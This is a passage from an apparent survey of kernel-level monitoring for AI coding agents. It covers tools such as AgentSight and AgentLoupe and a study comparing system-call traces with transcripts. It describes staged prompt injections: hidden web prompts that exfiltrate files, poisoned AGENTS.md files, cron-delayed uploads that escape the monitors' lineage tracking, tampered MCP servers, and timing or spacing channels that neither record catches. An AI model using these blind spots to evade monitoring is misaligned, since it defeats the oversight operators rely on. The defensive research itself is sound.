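AgentSight, the 2025 monitor introduced earlier, records the model traffic with probes on the encryption library and the actions of the agent and its descendant processes with kernel probes. Providers often send a reply as a stream of small fragments, which AgentSight reassembles into complete messages.

A component called the correlator then works out which reply led to which action. Zheng and colleagues designed it to use three clues:

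- Process lineage links an action to the agent, even through several layers of shells and scripts.
- Timing links an action to a reply that arrived shortly before it. The window is 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses and commands from a reply in the arguments of later system calls.

Suppose the model replies with the `curl` command that uploads `notes.txt`, and about 40 milliseconds later a child process of the agent calls `execve` with exactly those arguments. Lineage, timing and arguments all agree, so the link is fairly safe. But if the reply is just `make`, the build may run for a minute and open hundreds of source files that the reply didn't mention. Lineage still connects those files to the agent, but not to a particular reply. Timing is also ambiguous when several agents receive replies within the same half second. Zheng and colleagues claim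 that the three clues together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they don't report how often the links are correct.

Finally, AgentSight gives the linked events to a second language model and prompts it to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. The agent keeps working during this analysis, so an alert can arrive after the harm is done.

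To capture an agent's traffic, AgentSight has to find the encryption functions that the agent uses. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for a later release, Claude Code and Gemini CLI have their own copy of the encryption library built into the executable, so a probe on the system's shared copy captures none of their traffic. AgentSight now looks for the built-in copies when it launches an agent. This doesn't work for Cursor, an AI code editor, because its encryption functions are in a file without function names and its messages are in a format that AgentSight doesn't decode. AgentSight reads Cursor's own session files instead, so the record is no longer independent of the software being monitored.

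### One staged injection

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a single prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to clone and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd` and send it to a server, using a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, which the correlator merged into 37. The second model gave these a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

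Knowing the task helped here because the system calls alone could more easily have had an innocent explanation. Many ordinary programs read `/etc/passwd`, which lists a computer's user accounts, and a build may contact several servers to download components. The system calls also would not have shown that the command came from a web page.

But one success does not establish AgentSight's recall, since a detector that caught only one attack in five would still pass a single test a fifth of the time. The case also doesn't give a false-positive rate, because Zheng and colleagues don't report the second model's output on harmless builds. The attack was also fairly conspicuous, since an agent compiling a C program has no reason to send a list of user accounts to an unknown server. An injection that made the agent upload the build log to the wrong server would be harder to distinguish from the task.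 The paper's other two case studies concern malfunctions, not attacks.

AgentSight's overheads, which averaged 2.9 percent in the tests described earlier, leave out the price of running the second model.

### How far to trust the second model

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five language models logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. About half came from their own virtual machines and the rest from DARPA's OpTC release. In one task, the models had to decide whether a log contained an attack. The researchers converted the logs into lists of graph edges and split them into chunks of 400 lines. They credited a model with finding an attack if it flagged any chunk of the log containing it, and counted every flagged chunk of a harmless log as a false positive.

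| Model | Attacks found, lab | Harmless chunks flagged, lab | Attacks found, OpTC | Harmless chunks flagged, OpTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 (14%) | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
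| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |

The two Gemini models flagged most of the harmless chunks, so their perfect recall means little. Llama made no mistakes on the lab logs but flagged one in six harmless chunks from OpTC. Even GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 8 percent would be a burden, because a minute of ordinary activity on an OpTC computer filled about 17 chunks on average, enough to produce more than one false alert a minute. The models' explanations suggest that unusual names and large volumes of activity caused many of the false alarms. An agent that writes and runs its own scripts could easily produce both.

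The second model's task in AgentSight is easier in some ways, because it gets only the agent's events and can compare them with the task the agent was given, which the models in this test could not do. Some models were also good at detecting data theft, the kind of attack in AgentSight's test. In a separate task, GPT-5 found all seven thefts across the two sets of logs, with three false alarms in about 76,000 lines. Newer models may do better than these five, which all date from 2025, but the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 also lost precision on noisier logs in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

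Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to mislead the model that reads AgentSight's log, but AgentSight's method makes such attacks possible. When an agent reads a malicious web page, the page's text goes into the agent's next request to its own model, so it can also end up in the log. An attacker could add a sentence to the page claiming that the user has already approved the upload.

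Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentSpy* that persuasive text can mislead model judges, which may also miss details and give different verdicts on the same trace. They instead apply fixed rules to system calls, so persuasive text can't change the outcome. The rules flagged four of the five attack categories tested, but they don't consider whether the user's task justified an action, which is the reason for reading the model traffic.

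### When another process acts later

Suppose the agent writes the `curl` command that uploads `notes.txt` into a script, `nightly.sh`, instead of running the command itself. It then schedules the script with `cron`, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. An hour later, after the agent has exited, `cron` starts a shell to run the script.

The new shell descends from `cron`, not from the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events. The delay is also thousands of times longer than the correlator's window. An hour-long window would include almost everything else the computer did in that time. If AgentSight collected events from all processes, argument matching might find the name `nightly.sh` in both the old reply and the new system call. But another program could have replaced the file in the meantime, and matching the name would not reveal that.

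Files can also carry an attack from one agent session to another. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes attacks that use skills, which are reusable sets of instructions and scripts for agents. A malicious skill might lead the agent to write false information or extra requirements into a file, and in a later session another malicious skill can lead the agent to act on that file. An investigator who looks only at the later session may find the file but not learn why it contains what it does.

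A monitor can preserve the link between an agent's instructions and its system calls by attaching an information-flow label to a file and passing that label to any process that later reads it.

### Passing a mark through a file

Cui and colleagues built Agent-Warden to do this with a single kind of mark, which means that an agent may have influenced a process or file. The agent starts with the mark, and four rules pass it on:

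- A new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it when it switches to another program with `execve`.
- A file gets the mark when a marked process successfully writes to it.
- A process gets the mark when it successfully reads from a marked file.
- When a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark.

Agent-Warden attaches a file's mark to its inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file does not remove the mark.

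Cui and colleagues write the rules as an update to a row of ones and zeros, with one position for each process or file:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is the row before an event. C(t) is a matrix of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which process or file could pass the mark and which could receive it. ⊗ is matrix multiplication with ones and zeros, and ∨ means "or", so existing marks stay in place.

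In an example with three entities, in the order agent, `nightly.sh`, shell, the row starts as [1, 0, 0]. When the agent writes the script, the multiplication gives [0, 1, 0] and the row becomes [1, 1, 0]. When the shell later reads the script, the multiplication gives [0, 0, 1] and the row becomes [1, 1, 1]. If the shell had read the script before the agent wrote to it, the multiplication would have given only zeros and the shell would have stayed unmarked. In practice, Agent-Warden updates the mark of the process or file that each event affects instead of multiplying matrices.

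To test the rules, Cui and colleagues gave an agent a prepared task. The agent started a script, which wrote a temporary file and used `mv` to rename it `target_cpuinfo`. Tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended, an unrelated monitoring script on the same machine started `cat` to read the renamed file. The mark passed from the file to `cat`, and then to the monitoring script when `cat` exited. Agent-Warden could therefore connect the monitoring script's later write to `monitor.log` with the agent. Langfuse, a tool that records what the agent's own software reports, had no record of what happened after the file passed to the monitoring script.

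Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two machines. This is good evidence that the rules work as designed along this path. But the researchers knew the path in advance and checked for it by hand, so the runs cover only one scenario. They don't report how many unrelated processes were also marked.

Agent-Warden's overhead reached the 3.5 percent mentioned earlier only on an Arm processor, and was at most 1.1 percent on an AMD desktop processor. Comparing these overheads directly with AgentSight's would be misleading because the synthetic workload did not include a language model.

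### A number for each request

Agent-Warden's mark shows that an agent was involved in an action, but not which of the agent's requests led to it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives each new prompt its own number. Like AgentSight, the monitor copies model traffic at the encryption library. A small program in the kernel recognises prompts and replies by keywords near the start of each message. When it finds a new prompt, it assigns a number to the thread that sent it, and that number becomes a label on the agent's later actions.

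The following table traces label 41 through the `cron` example. The times and the number are invented.

| Time | Event | Effect on label 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent sends a prompt to its model | The agent gets the label |
| 10:01 | The agent starts a shell | The shell inherits it |
| 10:01 | The shell writes `nightly.sh` and the schedule file | Both files get it |
| 10:05 | The agent and its shell exit | The files keep it |
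| 11:00 | `cron` opens the schedule file | `cron` gets it from the file |
| 11:00 | `cron` starts a new shell, which runs `nightly.sh` | The new shell inherits it |
| 11:00 | The new shell starts `curl`, which connects to a server | `curl` inherits it and passes it to the connection |

An investigator can then search for every record with label 41 and find the upload alongside the prompt from an hour earlier.

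AgentLoupe passes a file's label to a process when the process opens the file, whereas Agent-Warden waits for a successful read. AgentLoupe's rule should also cover programs that open a file and map it into memory, a case Agent-Warden misses, but it also labels programs that open a file and never read it. AgentLoupe can also pass labels between processes that communicate over a network socket.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. The first resembled the `cron` example, except that the scheduled script opened a reverse shell. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five model interactions and linked the shell's connection to the original request. In the second attack, an agent session added an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. The instruction told agents to respond to ordinary requests by running a command that printed "hacked".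 A later session opened the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

A language model then examined the linked records, much as in AgentSight, and gave both attacks a threat level of 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Bao and colleagues don't report how it rated a harmless scheduled job or edit to `AGENTS.md`. Users often ask agents for both, so an analyser that flagged every such case would be of little use. Bao and colleagues also argue that AgentSight would have failed to link either attack to its source. This follows from AgentSight's published design, but they seem not to have run it on these attacks, and they list such comparisons as future work.

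They did measure both monitors' overheads on the same machine, averaging five runs per task:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label passing | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's overheads here differ from its developers' figures by one to two percentage points, and the developers measured the highest overhead for writing code, not for understanding a repository, so small differences in the table mean little. Passing labels had the largest effect on compilation, raising the overhead from about zero to 7.7 percent. This makes sense because a compiler opens and writes many files in a short time. Bao and colleagues describe compilation as a task that minimises the overhead of passing labels, but their own measurements contradict this.

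### Labels that spread too far or stop too soon

In the example, `cron` got label 41 when it opened the schedule file. `cron` normally runs for as long as the computer is on, and each job it starts inherits its label. Under the rules so far, routine jobs such as deleting old logs would therefore also get label 41. This is the dependence explosion described earlier for `nginx`, and *HADES* (2024) describes it as a general problem with long-running processes.

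*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) explains that a process with m inputs and n outputs has up to m × n possible flows between them. An agent that reads 40 files and writes 10 therefore has up to 400 possible flows, even if each new file drew on only one or two of the files it read. A monitor could narrow these down by tracking data inside the process, but this tracking can slow a program by a factor of two to ten or more, and it couldn't follow the data through a model on a provider's server.

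AgentLoupe limits the spread of labels by starting a new one with each independent prompt. If an agent gets a label from `AGENTS.md` and then receives a user's request, AgentLoupe gives the agent a new label and records a link to the old one. It also blocks attempts to replace a newer label with an older one or to pass on a label from another session, and logs them so an investigator can still follow the connection. Operators can add expiry times and exclusion lists.

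The limits can also cause errors. Suppose a second agent session schedules another job, whose files have label 57. If `cron` already has label 41 from the first session, the published rules suggest that AgentLoupe would not replace it. The second job would then run under the first session's label, and only the log entry for the rejected change would point to the correct label.

A monitor could avoid this by letting a process hold several labels. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that stores a set of labels as 64 bits and combines two sets with a single OR operation, so that 0001 and 0100 become 0101. The result keeps both labels, but OR never removes one, so sets can only grow as they are combined. Using one bit per label also limits the system to 64 labels, far too few to give every prompt its own.

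Agent-Warden also loses the link when data moves through pipes, sockets or shared memory. It keeps its file marks only in memory, so restarting the computer erases them. The kernel can discard them sooner if it runs short of memory and drops unused inodes. The read in Cui and colleagues' test came only tens of seconds after the agent had finished, so the test gives little evidence of how well marks survive over days. Both systems also lose track of a file that leaves the machine. If an agent uploads a script to a shared repository and a colleague downloads it the next day, the colleague's copy has no label.

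Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the false-positive and false-negative rates of AgentLoupe's label passing "remain unquantified". They propose measuring these rates on recordings in which the true links are known. Agent-Warden has no such measurements either.

Researchers who label an agent's tool calls, rather than its system calls, have begun to measure this trade-off. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses label creep, in which the output of every operation that uses sensitive information is also labelled sensitive. *Sightline* (2026) tests a method that keeps only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced a tool call. On one agent, the method removed 50.0 percent of label creep with an episode miss rate of 3.9 percent, and almost all the links involved in attacks kept their labels. There are no comparable figures for AgentLoupe,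 so an operator who tightens its rules can't tell whether the change removes mostly false links or real ones.

### The privacy cost of reading model traffic

To link actions to instructions, AgentSight and AgentLoupe have to read everything the agent exchanges with its model. For a coding agent, this can include private source code, documents and whatever the user types. Encryption is meant to keep this text between the agent and the provider, but the monitor makes another copy. eunomia-bpf warns that AgentSight's logs and databases can include prompts, replies, file paths and request headers, and advises users to treat them as sensitive.

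AgentSight's recording command saves its database in the current directory by default. For a coding agent, this is usually the project folder, so a user could accidentally publish the database along with the code. The agent might also be able to read it there. A background mode stores its databases in the user's home directory.

If the second model belongs to a different provider, that company receives the text too. An organisation could avoid this by running a model on its own servers. Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download, made fewer errors than GPT-5 on Anand and colleagues' lab logs but raised twice as many false alarms on OpTC, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the organisation would lose.

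Agent-Warden doesn't read model traffic, so it avoids the problem but can't connect an action with an instruction. A compromise would be to keep labels for every session, store the text only briefly on the same machine, and let investigators read it only after an alert. This could work with alerts from fixed rules on system calls, but not with AgentSight's second model, which must read the text to raise an alert.

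## Comparing kernel records with agent transcripts

An agent's software usually keeps a transcript of each session, including the user's request, the model's messages, and every tool call and result. An operator can collect it without kernel probes, so a system-call trace is only worth collecting if it adds something the transcript leaves out. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, if an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's SSH keys and uploads them, the transcript records the command that ran the script, but not which files the script read or the address of the server. The trace records both, but not the instruction that led the agent to run the script.

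Zheng and colleagues combined the two kinds of record in AgentSight, but their single staged injection isn't enough to measure how much each record contributes. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 4,047 agent sessions in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. Their corpus, Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), has both records for every session, so they could run detectors on the transcript alone, the kernel trace alone, and both together.

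### One session, three records

King and colleagues ran each session in a fresh Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and process numbers. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could read, write and search files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. In 1,979 sessions it also had tools from a third-party server, reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. All credentials were fake, and a local stand-in accepted every outside connection so that no attack could reach a real target.

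Suppose the user asks for the state of a code repository, and a tampered MCP server answers correctly but also copies some credentials into a hidden file. The three records of this hypothetical session would contain the following:

| Record | How the researchers collect it | What it contains here |
|---|---|---|
| Tool manifest | They query each MCP server once, before the agent starts | The tool's name, description and inputs, all unchanged |
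| Transcript | Claude Code prints it during the session | The request, a call to the tool and a correct answer |
| System-call trace | `strace` follows every process in the session | The server opening the credentials and writing the hidden file |

The sensor recorded 15 system calls that start processes, use files or use the network, and produced about 3,500 events in an average session. It did not record some calls that an attacker might use, such as those that rename files or change their permissions. Because the researchers saved the manifest only once, they would also miss a server that changed its tool descriptions during a session.

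This design assigns events to sessions without guesswork. `strace` attaches to the session's root process and follows all its descendants. None of these can be outside the session's container, and each container has its own log. To check this, King and colleagues ran three simultaneous sessions ten times and gave each session a unique tag that its processes put into commands, file names and data. None of the 8,240 recorded events contained another session's tag. Only 720 log lines contained any tag, but a separate check of which container each process belonged to also found no errors.

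The method doesn't work for an agent built into a code editor, or for one already running when the sensor started. It also assigns events only to a session, not to a particular tool call, so it doesn't address the harder problem that AgentSight's correlator is designed to solve.

### Six routes and twelve mechanics

The attacks reached the agent by six routes: a tampered MCP server, a file, a web page, the user's own prompt, a memory file that the agent reads in later sessions, and retrieved documents or chains of several steps. The researchers made the tampered servers by modifying 31 real ones. They sorted the attacks into 17 threat models, most of which pair a route with a goal, such as a file that leads the agent to run a shell command. Three of the 17 produced no successful attacks because the agent refused to comply.

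King and colleagues also grouped the attacks into 12 mechanics by what they do, regardless of how they arrive. This grouping suits a study of monitoring because a shell command produces much the same system calls whether the instruction came from a file or a web page.

They then gave the detectors three views of each session. The kernel view has 57 numbers. Three describe the session as a whole, 42 give the count, logarithm and share of each of 14 system calls, eight compare pairs of calls, and four count addresses and file paths. The application view has 29 numbers drawn from the manifest, the prompt and the tool calls, such as the length of the tool descriptions and the share of calls that failed. The combined view has all 86 numbers.

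None of the 86 numbers identifies a file or a server. As with ADFA-LD, the early dataset of system call numbers, a detector that uses only these features can't distinguish a session that reads a private key from one that reads a public page if their counts are the same. The application features are just as crude, since they measure how often a tool's description uses commanding language but not what it tells the agent to do.

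Language models received text instead. Their input was the manifest and the transcript for the application view, and a short summary for the kernel view. The summary contained the call counts, every address contacted and every path under `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

King and colleagues tested ten detectors from four families. Two were sets of decision trees, two were neural networks already trained on many other tables of numbers, three were Qwen language models given instructions and 14 labelled examples, and three were smaller language models fine-tuned on ACE.

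In the test on familiar attacks, the training data included all 12 mechanics. In the test on unfamiliar ones, the researchers divided the attacks into seven families and left one family at a time out of training, along with harmless sessions from the same servers. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors and for Falco, the rule-based monitor.

| Detector | Familiar: application | Familiar: kernel | Familiar: both | Unfamiliar: application | Unfamiliar: kernel | Unfamiliar: both |
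|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.988 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN (pretrained on tables) | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.986 | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B (prompted) | 0.676 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fine-tuned) | 0.919 | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
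| Falco (default rules) | – | 0.565 | – | – | 0.572 | – |

The familiar scores are probably too optimistic. About 2,800 sessions ran one of 141 malicious designs, roughly 20 sessions per design. King and colleagues appear to have balanced the split by mechanic without keeping all of a design's sessions on the same side. A detector could then score well by recognising designs from its training data, which would be a form of data leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found that 65.2 percent of the papers it examined had data leakage or were likely to.

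On unfamiliar attacks, adding the trace to the transcript improved all ten detectors, and the 95 percent interval for each improvement was above zero. Adding the transcript to the trace clearly improved only four detectors and clearly harmed one, Llama. The other five results were compatible with no change. Operators who already keep transcripts therefore have good reason to add a trace, but adding transcripts to an existing trace might help little, depending on the detector.

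King and colleagues suggest that Llama overfitted to the transcript text. The smallest fine-tuned model also did slightly worse with both records, and they suggest it lacked the capacity to use them. Both explanations are possible, but they are somewhat hard to reconcile because the middle-sized model had neither problem. The researchers trained each model only once for each view and split, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

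The prompted models' scores depended heavily on their instructions. With a plain prompt and no examples, Qwen3-80B scored 0.512 on the combined view, about chance. It reached 0.810 only when the prompt included labelled examples and descriptions of common attacks. Those descriptions mentioned signs such as unexpected shell commands and writes to side logs, so the "unfamiliar" families weren't entirely new to it.

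The comparison is also somewhat unfair to transcripts. The user's prompt was missing from 1,176 of the 4,047 recorded transcripts, and without it a detector can't determine whether an action fits the task. Even in sessions that included the prompt, however, the application view scored below the kernel view for all six language models. The larger gap in the study is that it didn't test a frontier model on the transcripts. Such a model might detect a suspicious instruction that a small model or a count of commanding phrases would miss.

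### Counts beat sequences here

King and colleagues also tried four neural networks on the raw stream of system calls, including two that used the order of the calls, as Forrest's windows did. On unfamiliar attacks, all four scored between 0.517 and 0.578. XGBoost, which used only counts and ratios from each session, scored 0.750.

The results don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that order carries no useful signal beyond the counts. They also trained two ordinary neural networks from scratch on the same 57 kernel numbers that XGBoost used, and these networks reached only about 0.63. Much of the gap could therefore come from training neural networks on a few thousand sessions. For a corpus of this size, though, counts are clearly the more practical choice.

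### Which record reveals which attack

The next table shows the ten detectors' average AUROC for each mechanic. King and colleagues count a view as useful if its average is at least 0.75, and the table groups its rows by that rule.

| Mechanic | Malicious sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kernel evidence detects it; transcripts don't** | | | | |
| Copying secrets into a log | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
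| Poisoning an audit log | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Changing a tool's declared inputs | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| **Transcripts detect it; kernel evidence doesn't** | | | | |
| Injection through a retrieved reference | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| **Only the combination detects it** | | | | |
| Nudging the agent's preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| **Either record detects it** | | | | |
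| Injecting a shell command | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Reading credentials directly | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Making the agent write an unrequested file | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Instructions in a tool's description | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Exhausting the computer's resources | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Redirecting data to another server | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
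| Gaining persistence in several stages | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

Neither the read nor the write appears in the transcript when secrets are copied into a log, as in the hypothetical attack described earlier, so the application view detects the attack barely better than chance. The reverse is true of injection through a retrieved reference, which affects only the text and leads the agent to make few extra system calls.

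The grouping depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, kernel evidence would also count as useful for retrieved references and preferences. With a threshold of 0.80, instructions in tool descriptions and redirected data would need both records. The audit-log result is based on 11 malicious sessions. All these figures come from the test on familiar attacks. In the other test, each mechanic is missing from training in only one round, which would leave too little data for some rows.

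The kernel view detects changed tool inputs much better than the application view does. This seems odd, because the change is in the manifest, which is part of the application view. The way King and colleagues labelled the sessions is probably part of the reason.

### Labels taken from the evidence

A malicious instruction can fail if the agent ignores it or never uses the tampered tool. King and colleagues therefore wrote rules for most of the 141 designs, each describing the effect they expected, such as opening a credentials file and then sending data to a certain address. They labeled a session malicious only if the records matched the rule.

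| Label | What happened | Sessions | Treatment in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | The researchers loaded no malicious design | 1,225 | Negative |
| Malicious | The expected effect appeared | 1,358 | Positive |
| Dormant | The agent never used the tampered tool | 1,002 | Negative |
| Latent | The agent used it, but the effect did not appear | 396 | Left out |
| Latent, with no rule that could match | The agent used it, but neither record could confirm an effect | 66 | Negative |

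Fixed rules have one advantage over labels from a language model, which is that anyone can check them. But the rules use the same records as the detectors. Of the 141 designs, 70 have rules that use only the kernel trace, 57 have rules that use the manifest or transcript at least in part, and 14 have no rule. If the label depends on whether a file was opened and data was sent, a detector that receives counts of `openat` and `sendto` has an advantage over one that receives the transcript.

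As a partial check, King and colleagues kept only the 239 malicious sessions from designs whose main effect appears in the application record or in both records. The fine-tuned and table-trained models still did better on unfamiliar attacks with kernel evidence than with application evidence, and for the fine-tuned models the gap grew from 0.16–0.23 to 0.37–0.42. So the kernel view's advantage doesn't come only from rules that use the trace alone. But this check covers less than a fifth of the malicious sessions, and it can't separate designs with effects in both records from those that affect only the text.

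The dormant sessions create a different bias. If a server has changed its declared inputs, its manifest looks the same whether or not the agent later uses the tool. A detector that flags the changed manifest in a dormant session is right about the server, but the main test counts the flag as a false alarm. Kernel evidence is less affected because unused malicious code makes no system calls. That may be why kernel evidence does so well on changed inputs, where 46 of the 214 negative sessions were dormant.

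The researchers tested how much the definition matters by rescoring seven trained detectors on unfamiliar attacks. The seven families in this test include 356 of the 396 latent sessions. Counting those sessions as malicious changed the AUROC by between −0.045 and +0.010 across all views. For example, XGBoost with both records went from 0.850 to 0.830. Leaving these ambiguous sessions out therefore did not inflate the main results very much.

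Also counting dormant sessions as malicious lowered the AUROC by 0.081 to 0.179. XGBoost with both records fell to 0.709, Llama's kernel score fell from 0.922 to 0.752, and TabPFN on the application view fell to chance. The drop is unsurprising because nothing harmful happened in these sessions and the detectors had been trained to classify them as harmless. Retraining them with the broader definition might improve the results. As they stand, the detectors are suited to finding attacks that took effect, and an operator looking for every tampered server would need another method.

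Inspecting the manifest isn't enough to detect malicious MCP servers either. When King and colleagues ran Cisco's open-source scanner on the sessions with MCP servers, it flagged 15.9 percent of the malicious sessions and 16.3 percent of the others. Of the 82 malicious server designs, 52 changed only the server's behaviour, not its manifest.

A tampered tool could instead write to a separate log whenever its malicious code ran. This would give labels that didn't depend on either record and would also reveal attacks whose effects the researchers hadn't anticipated.

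### When file names give the attack away

Llama scored 0.922 on kernel records, the highest score in the test on unfamiliar attacks, and King and colleagues call this the strongest result overall. Unlike XGBoost, Llama could read the actual addresses and the names of files under `/tmp`, many of which the researchers had invented for their attacks.

They tested how much this mattered by replacing most of the addresses and names with generic markers while keeping the counts. The original model's AUROC fell to 0.620. A new model trained on the redacted summaries reached 0.759, with a 95 percent interval from 0.686 to 0.836. This is close to the 0.750 XGBoost reached from kernel counts alone. *Chasing Shadows* lists this kind of problem as a common pitfall, in which a model adapts to unrelated artefacts in the data.

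Redaction also removes evidence that a real analyst would want, such as where data went. But an attacker can easily rename a file, so about 0.75 seems safer than 0.92 as an estimate of how much these summaries reveal about an unfamiliar attack. The file names probably mattered more than the reserved test addresses used as attack destinations, because only 2.7 percent of malicious sessions connected to one of those addresses. Qwen2.5-7B's combined score of 0.920 may also depend on the file names, since they were in its input.

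### Ordinary medians and extreme tails

The typical malicious session looks much like a harmless one. In both groups, the median number of `execve` calls was 7 and the median number of outside addresses was 11. The 90th percentile for `execve` calls was 24 in harmless sessions and 26 in malicious ones, but the 99th percentile was 63 in harmless sessions and 23,453 in malicious ones. Attacks that exhaust the computer's resources probably account for many of the largest values.

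King and colleagues conclude that the separation lies almost entirely in the tails. This is true of the individual features, but it can't explain the detectors' scores. Suppose the top 10 percent of malicious sessions scored above every harmless session, and the other 90 percent were indistinguishable from harmless ones. The AUROC would be

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

XGBoost's kernel score on familiar attacks was 0.931, so it must use combinations of features that look ordinary individually. This helps detection but makes alerts harder to explain, because an analyst can't point to a single abnormal count.

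It also helps explain why Falco did badly. Falco's default rules treat a new shell, a read of `/etc/passwd` or a hidden temporary file as suspicious, and Claude Code causes all three during ordinary work. At least one rule matched in every session, so Falco had full recall and a false-positive rate of 100 percent. Rules written for agents can work better. Bühler and colleagues' AgentSpy rules, described earlier, raised no false alarms in 50 runs, although 50 runs are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent.

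### A different agent

A detector trained on ACE might learn patterns specific to Claude Code instead of signs of an attack. King and colleagues therefore recorded another 592 sessions with Devstral 2, a model from Mistral, running in a small Python program they wrote. For each of five attack families, they trained or prompted the detectors only on ACE sessions from that family. This tests whether a detector works on a new agent, but not whether it works on a new kind of attack.

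| Detector | View | Mean AUROC | Lowest family | Highest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 | 0.718 | 0.995 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 | 0.418 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-80B (prompted) | Both | 0.998 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (fine-tuned) | Kernel | 0.849 | 0.605 | 1.000 |

The researchers traced TabPFN's failure to one feature, the number of paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code always writes temporary files there, so the number was never zero in ACE. The new agent kept its results in memory, and the number was zero in 57 percent of its sessions. An operator who changes agents, or perhaps just updates one, could break a detector in the same way.

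Qwen's near-perfect score is probably due more to the new sessions being easy to classify than to Qwen's ability, since it reached only 0.835 on familiar attacks in ACE with more examples. The new set has just 13 malicious designs, and its harmless tasks include simple ones such as arithmetic.

Even with these sessions included, one small model, Haiku, produced 87 percent of the data. A more capable model might refuse some of the attacks that worked on Haiku, or carry out others more thoroughly. The ACE sessions were also very short, with half ending within 8.8 seconds and 90 percent within 22.4 seconds. A coding agent that works for an hour makes far more routine system calls, so a handful of malicious ones would change its counts much less.

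### Alerts after the session ends

All the detectors evaluate a session after it ends, when its counts are complete. They can help an investigator decide which sessions to read, but they can't stop a credential from being sent out, because that requires a decision before the action takes effect.

The threshold determines how many sessions an investigator would have to read. King and colleagues tested XGBoost with both records on sessions that had MCP servers, again with familiar attacks. With the false-positive rate limited to 1 percent, it found 86.2 percent of the malicious sessions. In the earlier example of a company with 10 attacks in 10,000 sessions, it would find about nine of them and raise up to 100 false alerts. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sessions they used for scoring, so a real deployment would probably do somewhat worse.

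Qwen3-80B did much worse than its AUROC suggests. It gave many sessions the same score, so no threshold could keep false alarms low without missing nearly all the attacks. Its recall was 0.7 percent with the false-alarm rate capped at 5 percent, and 73.3 percent with a cap of 10 percent.

### Attacks with no signature in either record

King and colleagues describe three classes of attack as undetectable with their two kinds of evidence. In the first, a tampered tool returns false or altered content. The second sends information through the timing of the agent's calls, and the third hides it in the spacing of ordinary text. The researchers had no rule that could confirm these attacks, so they labelled the sessions as negative. Detecting one in the familiar-attack test would therefore have counted as a false positive.

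"Undetectable" is a little too strong a word for these attacks, because `strace` logged the time of each call to the microsecond and the transcript contains the text that tools returned. King and colleagues propose adding monitors for timing and for the content of tool results, and a monitor that looked for odd spacing or intervals might find some of the attacks without a new sensor. False content is harder to detect. If a tool reports that a failed test passed, the transcript accurately records that report and the system calls can be the same as for a correct one, so a monitor would have to check independently whether the test had passed.

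## Blocking agent actions on the basis of observed effects

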